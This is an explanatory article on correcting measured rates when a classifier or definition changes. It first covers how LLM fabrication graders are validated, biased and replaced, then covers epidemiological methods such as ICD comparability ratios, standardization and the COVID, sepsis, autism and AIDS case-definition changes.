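In 2024, automatic graders did little better than chance on hard cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) took articles on which five automatic graders often disagreed and had 11 annotators label ten models' summaries of them. They then tested a dozen graders against those labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 45% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

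The annotators also disagreed about what to count. They could mark a passage as "unwanted" (a clear fabrication), "benign" (absent from the article but supported by general knowledge) or "questionable" (a matter of opinion). Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.75 for the clear categories and 0.58 when the borderline ones were included. Counting all three kinds of passage instead of only the unwanted ones raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 49% to 84% and moved its rank from fourth to seventh.

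*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, a grader developed partly at Vectara. Before grading a summary, FaithJudge reads other models' summaries of the same article, with human notes on their fabrications. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on an expanded FaithBench set. HHEM-2.1-Open, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard at the time, reached 53% when it graded whole summaries and 67% when it graded claim by claim.

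A balanced accuracy of 53% means a J of about 0.05, so a 20-point gap between two models would shrink to one point. The 53% figure understates HHEM's accuracy, because Bao and colleagues had used HHEM to pick the difficult articles. On three other sets, it scored between 64% and 77%. Still, FaithJudge ranked the ten models much more like people did, putting 6 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard. FaithJudge, however, needs annotated summaries of every article in the test.

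FaithJudge's sensitivity and specificity depend on how the tester treats borderline summaries. The table uses the counts for all 750 summaries that Tamber and colleagues published.

| Benign and questionable summaries | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 66% | 81% | 87% |
| Counted as fabrications | 73% | 72% | 87% |
| Counted as acceptable | 53% | 81% | 72% |

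Tamber and colleagues observe that FaithJudge tends to report too few fabrications. This is true on these articles, where fabrications are very common. But with the sensitivity and specificity in the first row, it would report too many on any test with a true rate below about 42%. For example, a model with a true rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 17%. However, FaithJudge may well raise fewer false alarms on easier articles.

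### What an agreement figure can hide

Testers often measure a grader's quality by the percentage of its verdicts that match those of human judges. For the grader used at GPT-5's launch, this was 75%. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the human judges had. This is plausible for a grader with web access, and if it is true, 75% understates the grader's accuracy. But a review of disagreements cannot reveal errors that both the grader and the human judges missed.

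Very different graders can agree with the labels equally often. If 10% of the claims in a sample are false, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% agrees with the labels 75% of the time. A grader with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80% also agrees 75% of the time, but it is nearly useless, with a J of 0.1.

OpenAI's 75% agreement rate probably also comes from a sample with unusually many doubtful claims. In the main test, the grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If people flagged fewer, they and the grader could have disagreed on at most about 26% of a random sample, and disagreement would be that high only if they almost never flagged the same claim.

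*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Four models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a title counted as a fabrication if it was missing from the catalogue. In a sample of toy recommendations, 94% of the titles were in the catalogue according to a common text-matching rule, but only 49% according to a human annotator. The fabrication rate was therefore 6% using the rule and 51% using the annotator.

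Ravikumar recommends choosing the grader whose overall fabrication rate is closest to the rate from human labels, and adopted a Claude model on that basis. It made 24 mistakes on 201 hand-labelled titles, but they partly cancelled out, so its rate was only 4 points too high. This method is reasonable for a single survey but risky for comparing releases, because the mistakes cancel only near one fabrication rate. Ravikumar's counts imply a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 88% for fabrications. At the sample's true rate of 36%, the observed rate is 40%, but if the next model's true rate were 10%, the observed rate would be 20%.

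### Errors in the answer key

A grader can follow its instructions and still misgrade an answer because the reference answer is wrong. OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent had exposed possible flaws in SimpleQA's answer key, such as inaccuracies in Wikipedia.

Wrong reference answers can reverse a comparison, because the grading credits a model that copies a mistake from Wikipedia and penalizes one that finds the right answer. The published error rates were 7.9% for the agent and 4.6% for o3 with browsing. If 66 of SimpleQA's four thousand questions had wrong reference answers, and o3 always copied the mistake while the agent always found the right answer, both models would have a true error rate of about 6.3%. With more than 66 such questions, under the same assumptions, the agent would be more accurate. OpenAI did not publish the number of flawed questions, so it remains uncertain whether the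 agent was a regression from o3.

The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot account for errors in the answer key if the people who check the grader rely on the same key, because they would mark the grader's verdicts on the affected questions as correct. They need to check the facts independently for at least a sample of the questions.

### Negative rates and differences between models

The corrected rate is negative if the observed rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. This happened for three of the four models in Ravikumar's film results. The grader appears to have wrongly rejected one of 40 real films in the validation sample, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and the models' observed rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. Because the false-alarm rate determines whether the result is negative, checking more real films would have helped more than checking more invented ones, though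 Ravikumar attributes the problem to having only three invented films in the sample. One false alarm in 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for an AI grader that decided whether two peer-review comments were similar. This is harmless for a single estimate, but an average of many such estimates would be too high. Replacing negative estimates with zero can also make two models look equal when the data only show that both rates are low.

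The correction fails more seriously when the grader's accuracy differs between the models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 5%, but the newer one writes in a style that confuses grader 1, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The observed rates are 8.75% and 10.65%. Correcting both with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the older model gives 5% and 7.5%, which widens the false gap from 1.9 points to 2.5.

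Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large graded their responses. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
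|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared validation sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With a shared sample, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind, and the interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Using separate samples removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a newer method, got the direction right but overstated the lead. When J is this low, no formula will make the comparison reliable, and the tester needs a better grader or more human labels.

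### Graders that favour related models

A grader's accuracy may also vary because it favours its own answers or those of models from the same family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an output failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On HealthBench, a medical test without objective answers, GPT-5 inflated its own score by about 4 points out of 100. A majority vote among several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

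This bias lowers the grader's sensitivity to false claims in its own answers. If grader 1 missed 30% of its own false claims instead of 20%, and its true rate was 5%, its measured rate would be 8.25% instead of 8.75%. This advantage is only half a percentage point because few of the claims are false. It would be 5 percentage points on a difficult test where half the answers were false.

Estimates of this favouritism vary across other studies, partly because it is hard to separate from general leniency. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found that four of five graders rated their own medical answers 8 to 16 points higher than graders from other families did. A grader that was lenient towards every model would produce the same result.

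In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoid this by making each grader choose between two answers, so that it cannot be lenient to both. Each of the four model families received more support from its related grader than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. But the graders were choosing the better answer overall, so the difference may not be the same for factual accuracy.

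*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A likely reason, according to Awuni and colleagues, is that graders tend to prefer text they find predictable, and related models write similar text.

Not every grader favours models from its own family. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five graders scored two small models acting as a dental hygiene coach, and one of the measures was how often the graders flagged hallucinations. None of them met the study's criterion for favouring its own family. The evidence suggests that family preference is common but varies with the grader and the task, so testers should measure it for their own grader.

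OpenAI used o3 to grade long answers from both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors. The real advantage was larger than reported if o3 graded its own answers more leniently, and smaller if it graded gpt-5-thinking's more leniently. Human labels for a sample of each model's answers would show which.

### The uncertainty of the validation sample

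A corrected rate is uncertain because the test has a limited number of claims and because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the grader marks n claims, and people have separately labelled a validation sample with F false and T true claims. The formula that Lee and colleagues use, rewritten for fabrications, gives the variance of the corrected rate as

[ q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/F + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/T ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

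The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. (Lee and colleagues also make slight adjustments for small samples.) When fabrications are rare, the uncertainty in specificity matters a great deal, but the uncertainty in sensitivity hardly matters because p² is tiny.

Suppose people label 100 false and 100 true claims, and grader 1 marks 4,000 others from the older model. The corrected rate is 5%, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, almost all of which comes from the 100 true claims. For this grader, the same number of labels would give the smallest margin with about ten true claims for every false one.

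A random sample of 1,000 claims, with about 50 false and 950 true, does better. The next table gives the margin for three methods that all use those 1,000 labels. The last two also use the grader's verdicts on another 4,000 claims.

| Method | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.2 points | ±1.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points | ±0.8 points |

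With grader 1, the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader and counting the fabrications people found. The Rogan-Gladen correction improves on that estimate only with the better grader, while PPI++ improves on it with both. PPI++ starts with the rate people found in the sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's rate on the full test and its rate on the sample. As Fiedler explains, the adjustment shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse.

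A tester can resample the data instead of using formulas. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeated its calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new set of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity, and took the middle 95% of the results.

### Changing the grader

Testers regularly replace graders, usually for good reasons. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader of AA-Omniscience, choosing Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment. The company also replaced the graders of two other tests at the same time and moved all its published results to the new version. Scores on its Intelligence Index rose slightly, with most models moving by less than a point and the largest increase being 2.7 points.

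Moving every result to the new version was right, because it keeps old and new models comparable. But the Intelligence Index combines many tests, including another that changed in the same update, so a small change in the index could hide a larger one in AA-Omniscience. Readers who noted a model's hallucination rate in July cannot tell from the announcement how much of a later change came from Luna. Luna is also an OpenAI model and now grades OpenAI's releases, just as the earlier Gemini graders graded Google's. Using short reference answers probably limits any favouritism, but the announcement reports no separate check for each developer.

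OpenAI handled a similar change less well in the ChatGPT agent system card. After testing an earlier model, deep research, on expert questions in several languages, it made the grader stricter. OpenAI notes that deep research would score around 3% lower under the new grader, but the table still lists its old scores. Readers have to adjust the scores themselves using a rough average, which is less reliable than regrading.

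### A procedure for testers

Before grading starts, the tester should store every response and write down how to treat borderline cases. People then label a random sample of claims from each model, without seeing the model's name or the grader's verdict. The sample has to include claims that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal fabrications the grader missed.

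The people who label the claims should also search for evidence independently of the grader. In an early round, Ravikumar gave the annotator possible matches chosen by the same text-matching rule being tested. This hid every real title the rule had missed, so the rule appeared to miss none, and Ravikumar discarded those labels.

The tester then calculates sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with margins of error. If these values clearly differ between models, a shared correction is unsafe. If J is low for either model, it is better to publish the rate from the human labels alone. Otherwise, the tester can publish the corrected rate with its margin of error, along with the uncorrected rate and the size of the validation sample.

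When the grader changes, the tester should run the new one on the stored responses of every model in the comparison, and on the existing human-labelled samples to re-estimate sensitivity and specificity. Fiedler notes that this requires no new human labels, since the old ones describe the responses, not the grader. A new model added to the comparison does need its own labelled sample.

In the example at the start of this section, the measured fall from 8.75% to 3.35% is misleading. Regrading would lower the older model's rate to 5.7%, and correcting for the remaining grading errors would then give the true fall, from 5% to 2.5%. The tester should still report the older model's original 8.75%, labelled with the grader's version, so that readers can connect the new figures to the ones they already know.

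## How epidemiology handles a changed case definition

Epidemiologists can separate a real change in a disease from the effect of a new case definition in several ways, depending on their records. If they have detailed records of individual patients, they can apply both definitions to the same people. Otherwise, they need a statistical model or some part of the data that the new definition did not affect.

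### Classifying the same deaths twice

In the United States, recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Almost all of this drop came from the country's switch in 1999 from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 and ICD-10). A death certificate often lists several conditions, and coders follow the classification's rules to choose one as the underlying cause. Pneumonia is often the final complication of another illness, such as a stroke or cancer. Under ICD-10, coders choose that other illness as the underlying cause in many more of these cases than they did under ICD-9.

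A bridge study measures such an effect by classifying the same cases under both definitions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, did this for 1,852,671 American death certificates from 1996, 80% of that year's total. Each certificate already had an ICD-9 cause, and the team used software to assign an ICD-10 cause to nearly all of them. For each cause of death, they then calculated a comparability ratio:

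comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

For septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, the ratio is 21,258 / 17,791, or 1.19.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts |
| Septicemia | 1.19 | Coders now prefer it to pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
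| Cancer | 1.01 | Gains and losses nearly cancel |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.83 | Coders now prefer HIV when a certificate lists both |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders now prefer many other illnesses |

A ratio can be close to 1 even when large numbers of deaths move into and out of a category. Many deaths moved into the cancer category from pneumonia, and others moved out, mostly to HIV and tumours of uncertain behaviour.

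Anderson and colleagues multiplied the 1998 count by the ratio to make it comparable with the 1999 count. For influenza and pneumonia, 91,871 × 0.6982 gives 64,144 deaths, so the fall after this adjustment was 0.7%.

A bridge study needs original records detailed enough to apply both definitions. Applying both was laborious even with death certificates. The software rejected about a fifth of the 1996 certificates, more than 450,000, and staff had hand-coded only 13,703 of these in time for publication. Rejected certificates often mentioned rare or complicated causes, so the paper gives no ratios for causes that the sample represented poorly.

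### When a comparability ratio misleads

A ratio measured in one year can be wrong for another, and Alzheimer's disease is the clearest example. Under ICD-9, coders assigned a death to Alzheimer's disease only if the certificate gave a definite diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's dementia", they coded the death as presenile dementia. The ratio therefore depended on how often doctors used each wording, which was changing quickly.

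| Deaths under ICD-9 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 |
| Both, divided by Alzheimer's disease alone | 1.56 | 1.69 |

ICD-10 moved nearly all the presenile dementia deaths to Alzheimer's disease, so the last row approximates the comparability ratio. Applying the published ratio of 1.55 to the 1998 deaths would have shown a rise of about 9% in 1999 even if only the coding had changed. Anderson and colleagues warned of this and estimated that a ratio based on 1999 deaths could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

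A ratio also becomes outdated if officials change how they apply the new definition. In the bridge study, coders counted a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate explicitly mentioned a motor vehicle, which gave a ratio of 0.85. US officials then decided to count any vehicle accident on a road or highway, and the ratio rose to 0.98. Using the earlier ratio with deaths coded under the later rule would have produced a false increase of about 14%.

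Different groups may need different ratios, too. Suppose two states each have 100 deaths a year that mention Alzheimer's. In state A, doctors write "Alzheimer's disease" on 90 certificates and "Alzheimer's dementia" on 10, while in state B they write each phrase on 50. Under the old rule, the states record 90 and 50 deaths, and under the new one they record 100 each. The combined ratio is 200/140, or 1.43. Multiplying each state's old count by 1.43 gives about 129 deaths for state A and 71 for state B. Deaths would then appear to fall by 22% in state A and rise by 40% in state B, though each state had 100 deaths in both years.

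For this reason, Anderson and colleagues urged caution in applying their national ratios to single states or to groups by age, race or sex. *Health, United States*, a statistical report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also warns that the ratios may not suit demographic groups.

State officials used the national ratios anyway because they had little else. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* adjusts the state's 1998 septicemia deaths to 379, with a range of 375.3 to 382.7. The 1999 count of 376 falls inside that range, so the department concluded that mortality had not changed substantially. The conclusion is reasonable, but the range is far too narrow because it allows only for sampling error in the national ratio. By this method, 370 deaths would have looked like a real decline, even though a yearly count of this size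 typically varies by about 19 deaths through chance alone.

### Direct standardization

A trend can also mislead because the population has changed. For influenza and pneumonia, the size of the fall in mortality depends on whether we count deaths, divide them by the population or also adjust for age.

| Measure | 1998 | 1998, adjusted to ICD-10 | 1999 | Change before adjustment | Change after adjustment |
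|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91,871 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −30.7% | −0.7% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 34.0 | 23.7 | 23.4 | −31.2% | −1.3% |
| Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 23.5 | −32.1% | −2.9% |

The rate fell by more than the count because the population grew. The age-adjusted rate fell even more because the population also aged, and older people are more likely to die of pneumonia.

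The usual method of age adjustment is direct standardization. The epidemiologist divides the population into groups, called strata, and calculates a rate for each. The standardized rate is the average of these rates, weighted by a fixed standard population:

standardized rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ is the rate in the first stratum and w₁ is that stratum's share of the standard population, so the weights add up to 1. The same weights apply to every year.

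In the invented example below, a town of 100,000 people ages between two years.

| | Year 1: people | Year 1: deaths per 100,000 | Year 2: people | Year 2: deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80,000 | 100 | 60,000 | 90 |
| 65 and over | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 900 |
| Crude rate, whole town | 100,000 | 280 | 100,000 | 414 |
| Standardized to year 1 | | 280 | | 252 |

The death rate fell by 10% in both age groups, but the crude rate rose by 48% because the share of older people doubled. With the year 1 population as the standard, the year 2 rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 900 = 252, which is 10% lower than the year 1 rate.

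The method needs a rate for every stratum in every year, and rates in small strata can vary a lot by chance. The method removes only the differences that the strata capture, so standardizing by age, for example, does not adjust for a change in smoking.

The choice of standard population matters when rates in different strata move in opposite directions. Suppose the rate among younger people fell from 100 to 50 and the rate among older people rose from 1,000 to 1,100. The standardized rate would fall from 280 to 260 if older people made up 20% of the standard population, but rise from 550 to 575 if they made up 50%. Publishing the rates for each stratum is more informative in such a case.

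Standardization does not correct for a changed definition. Without the comparability ratio that Anderson and colleagues applied, the age-adjusted pneumonia rate dropped by 32.1%, so age adjustment alone would have made the false improvement look slightly larger.

### Recalculating an epidemic under one definition

Sometimes epidemiologists have only daily totals and have to estimate the effect of a new definition from the shape of the curve. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimates this effect for mainland China, where the National Health Commission issued seven versions of the case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020.

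Version 1 required a confirmed case to have a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a full genetic sequence of the virus. Version 2 also accepted a PCR test, which is much simpler than sequencing. Version 4 accepted links to other places with reported cases. Version 5 added a category for patients in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, whom doctors diagnosed from symptoms and a lung scan without a laboratory test.

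Hubei started using version 5 on February 12, and reported cases surged, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* gives a total of 19,198 for February 12 and 13. That is nearly a quarter of all the cases China had reported by May 10.

Tsang and colleagues modelled infections as growing at a constant exponential rate until the lockdowns began on January 23, and at a different rate afterwards. They assumed that each new definition multiplied the share of infections that officials counted by some factor, and estimated the factors that best fitted the number of cases by date of first symptoms.

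| Change of definition | Increase in the share of infections counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.9 |
| Version 2 to 4 | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| Version 4 to 5 | 4.2 times | 2.6 to 7.3 |

Version 3 changed only how doctors graded severity. Together, the multipliers imply that version 5 would have counted more than 80 times as many of the same infections as version 1. Tsang and colleagues estimated that applying version 5 to the whole outbreak would have given 232,000 cases by February 20 (interval 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the 55,508 that officials had reported.

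The changing definitions also made the epidemic seem to grow faster. Suppose that infections double in eight days, from 100 to 200 a day, while a broader definition raises the share counted from 10% to 20%. Recorded cases then rise from 10 to 40 a day, which looks like a doubling every four days. The effect in Wuhan before the lockdown was about this size: the estimated doubling time was 4.5 days without adjusting for the changed definitions and 8.7 days with the adjustment. Tsang and colleagues suggest that some early published estimates of how fast the virus spread were too high for this reason.

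This method needs far less data than a bridge study but relies on much stronger assumptions. The model holds growth constant before the lockdown, so it attributes any steepening of the curve to the new definitions, even if a greater supply of tests or a real acceleration caused it. The figure of 232,000 therefore estimates how many cases China would have counted under version 5 with enough laboratory tests from the start, which it did not have.

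*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* reached a different conclusion about the earlier versions. It found that the changes, apart from version 5, were relatively minor and that daily counts did not shift abruptly when officials released them. The two findings are compatible, because a broader definition may steepen the curve of a fast-growing epidemic without causing a visible jump. The estimated multipliers for the earlier versions therefore depend heavily on the assumption of constant growth.

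Tsang and colleagues also assumed that each change had the same effect everywhere in China, although the new category in version 5 applied only in Hubei. They estimated 50,000 cases for the rest of the country, where officials had reported 13,000. This estimate deserves less confidence than the one for Wuhan because it depends partly on a multiplier that probably reflects Hubei's special rule.

### A stable clinical definition of sepsis

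Hospitals hold much richer data, so researchers can apply one definition to every year. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by an infection. Many studies of how common it is in the United States rely on claims data, the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter for billing. These codes suggested a rapid rise in cases. According to *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, another possible cause is that doctors had become more aware of sepsis and hospitals had financial incentives to code patients as more severely ill.

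Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, instead searched electronic records for signs of sepsis that do not depend on a recorded diagnosis. A patient qualified if doctors had taken a blood culture, given new antibiotics for at least four days and recorded a sign of organ dysfunction, such as the start of mechanical ventilation. Patients who died or left for a hospice or another hospital sooner could qualify with fewer days. The trend analysis covered 7.8 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2014.

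| Definition | Yearly change in sepsis cases as a share of hospital stays | Yearly change in the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs, without lactate | +0.6% | −3.3% |
| Clinical signs, with lactate | +3.5% | −5.0% |
| Billing codes for severe sepsis or septic shock | +10.3% | −7.0% |

Over five years, the codes imply a 63% rise in sepsis, compared with 3% for the main clinical definition. The 95% interval for the clinical trend runs from −2.3% to +3.5% a year, which is compatible with no change.

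The share of patients meeting the clinical definition who also received a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, which is direct evidence that coding habits changed. That change would raise coded cases by only about 22%, so much of the increase must have come from patients who received a code without meeting the clinical definition.

The middle row of the table shows that the cases that meet a definition can change even when its wording does not. High blood lactate is a useful sign of sepsis, but doctors were testing for it more often each year. Rhee and colleagues treated missing laboratory results as normal, so a patient could meet this criterion only if someone had ordered the test. They expected this problem and decided before the analysis to leave lactate out of the main trend. In a second analysis that included it, sepsis appeared to be rising.

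Such a parallel definition needs detailed records in a consistent format over the whole period. It can make some errors. When doctors reviewed 510 records from five hospitals, the clinical definition had found about 70% of the true cases, compared with 32% for the codes. But the trend is reliable only if the shares of patients the definition misses and wrongly includes stay about the same from year to year. Rhee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in treatment, such as starting drugs for low blood pressure earlier, could also have affected their counts.

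A correction for coding that works in one country may not work in another. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* made a similar comparison for 2009 to 2018, with rates standardized to the 2008 population. Sepsis rose 2.8% a year when measured by clinical signs but fell 4.0% a year when measured by explicit sepsis codes. An analyst who assumed that codes exaggerate growth, as they did in the United States, would have adjusted the Hong Kong figures in the wrong direction.

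The gap between clinical and code-based case counts also varies. For 2019, *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* reports sepsis in 4.1% of patients by record review and 1.0% by explicit codes, a ratio of about 4. In the American data for 2014, the clinical definition with lactate found 2.2 times as many cases as explicit codes. The clinical methods differ, which may account for some of the difference between the ratios, but neither ratio would be safe to use in the other setting.

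### Case fatality and infection fatality

The sepsis figures also show how a changed definition can affect death rates. The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell by 7.0% a year when cases were identified by billing codes, about twice as fast as when they were identified by clinical signs. This is probably because hospitals began to code milder cases, which added many survivors to the denominator but fewer deaths to the numerator.

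The same problem occurs with infectious diseases, for which epidemiologists distinguish two measures:

case fatality = deaths among recorded cases / recorded cases

infection fatality = deaths among infected people / all infected people

Case fatality can change when the case definition or the amount of testing changes, even if the disease is as deadly as before. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimated that officials had detected about 3.5% of infections before January 19, 2020, and 36.6% afterwards. Suppose 10,000 people are infected, 100 of them die and officials record every death. Infection fatality is 1%. Case fatality is 100/350, or 29%, at the lower detection rate and 100/3,660, or 2.7%, at the higher one, so the disease would seem to have become about ten times less deadly.

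In practice a narrow definition also misses some deaths, which makes the difference smaller. Delay causes an error in the other direction, because some people already counted as cases will die later. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* used an interval of 17.8 days from first symptoms to death. At Wuhan's adjusted doubling time of 8.7 days, the number of cases would quadruple in that interval. Dividing the deaths so far by the cases so far would then give about a quarter of the eventual case fatality.

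To calculate the infection fatality rate, epidemiologists need to estimate how many people were infected, including those who never saw a doctor. They can do this by testing a representative sample of the population for antibodies. This assumes that the test works equally well for mild infections and that the people who agree to take it are typical.

The infection fatality rate can also mislead when someone applies it to a different population. If a disease kills 0.1% of infected younger people and 5% of infected older people, the overall rate is 0.6% in a place where a tenth of infected people are older, but 1.6% in a place where three tenths are. The rate for each age group transfers more safely between the two places than the overall rate does.

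Counting only deaths in hospital also leaves some deaths out of the numerator. In the American sepsis data, more patients left for a hospice each year. Under the main clinical definition, the share who died in hospital fell by 3.3% a year, but the share who died in hospital or went to a hospice fell by only 1.3% a year, which was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent improvement in survival probably came from more patients dying outside the hospital.

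### Dividing a rise in autism between reporting and other causes

Denmark changed two rules for recording autism in consecutive years. In 1994 it moved from ICD-8 to ICD-10, which covers a wider range of autism spectrum disorders. An autism researcher said in Consultant360's *Reporting may explain rise in Danish autism cases* that ICD-8 had defined autism so poorly that doctors almost never diagnosed it before the change. In 1995 the national register began to include outpatient diagnoses.

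Stefan Hansen and two colleagues estimated in *JAMA Pediatrics* how much of the later rise came from these changes. They followed 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991. By the end of 2011, 3,956 of them had a diagnosis, but only 192 had received it before 1994 and another 100 in 1994 or 1995 (Healio, 2014).

These counts alone cannot separate the causes, partly because the children were also growing older. When Denmark adopted ICD-10, a child born in 1980 was about 14 and one born in 1991 was about 3. According to Science News' *Increase in Denmark’s autism diagnoses caused by reporting changes*, the researchers instead estimated a child's chance of being diagnosed before and after each change. A sudden jump at the time of a change counts as an effect of reporting.

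The next step is to estimate what the final rate would have been without the changes:

share due to reporting = (final rate − final rate expected without the changes) / (final rate − starting rate)

In an invented example, the rate rises from 10 to 60 diagnoses per 10,000 children, and the model predicts it would have reached 30 under the old rules. The change in reporting accounts for 30 of the 50 extra diagnoses, or 60%.

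For Denmark, The Transmitter's *Rise in autism fueled mainly by diagnostic changes* reports that the new criteria account for about a third of the rise in autism diagnoses, the inclusion of outpatient diagnoses for 42%, and both together for about 60%. The separate shares add up to 75%, more than the combined figure, because the effects overlap. An outpatient with a disorder that only ICD-10 recognized needed both changes to appear in the register, so the diagnosis counts towards both shares. If each change removes its own share of the remaining rise, 67% × 58% leaves 39% unexplained, close to the 40% left by the combined figure.

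The Transmitter suggests that growing public awareness may account for the remaining 40%. Aarhus University's *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism* quotes one of the researchers, Erik Parner, who wanted to keep looking for causes. The data fit both views. They cannot distinguish a gradual increase in autism from a gradual increase in doctors' readiness to diagnose it, so the 40% is not an estimate of how much autism itself increased.

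This approach needs long records of individuals and exact dates for each change. It works best when everyone adopts a new rule at once. If doctors took years to apply the new criteria fully, the model would attribute some of the effect to other causes. It would also attribute a new clinic's diagnoses to the rule if the clinic opened in the same year. The estimates for each change in Denmark are less certain than the total, because the changes came only a year apart and few children were diagnosed in between.

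The shares may not apply to other groups or countries. The Transmitter reports that the new criteria mainly affected diagnoses in boys, so applying the average share to girls would probably exaggerate the effect. The 42% would not apply to a country that had always registered outpatients. In an interview, *Rise In Autism Rates Largely Due to Changes in Diagnostic Criteria*, Hansen left open whether countries with similar changes would show similar numbers.

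### Marking a break in the AIDS series

When a new definition covers a much larger group of people, epidemiologists may mark a break in the series and separately track the cases that still meet the old definition. The United States did this for AIDS when it expanded the definition on January 1, 1993. The earlier definition depended mainly on opportunistic illnesses, which take advantage of a weakened immune system. The expansion added people with HIV who had a very low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, or any of three further conditions, including tuberculosis of the lungs.

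CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* shows that reported cases more than doubled. The last row of the table comes from a later report, CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*.

| Measure | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported cases | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| Reported cases that met the old definition | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
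| Estimated diagnoses of opportunistic illness | 60,000 | 62,000 | +3% |

CDC cautioned that the second row, though it looks like a consistent series, was "not a precise measure" of what the old definition would have found. Once a clinic had reported a patient for a low CD4 count, it might not report an opportunistic illness that followed, which lowered the old-definition count. But health departments that followed up these patients might find illnesses they would otherwise have missed. In the first quarter of 1993, reports under the old definition rose, which CDC attributed to changes in how health departments searched for cases.

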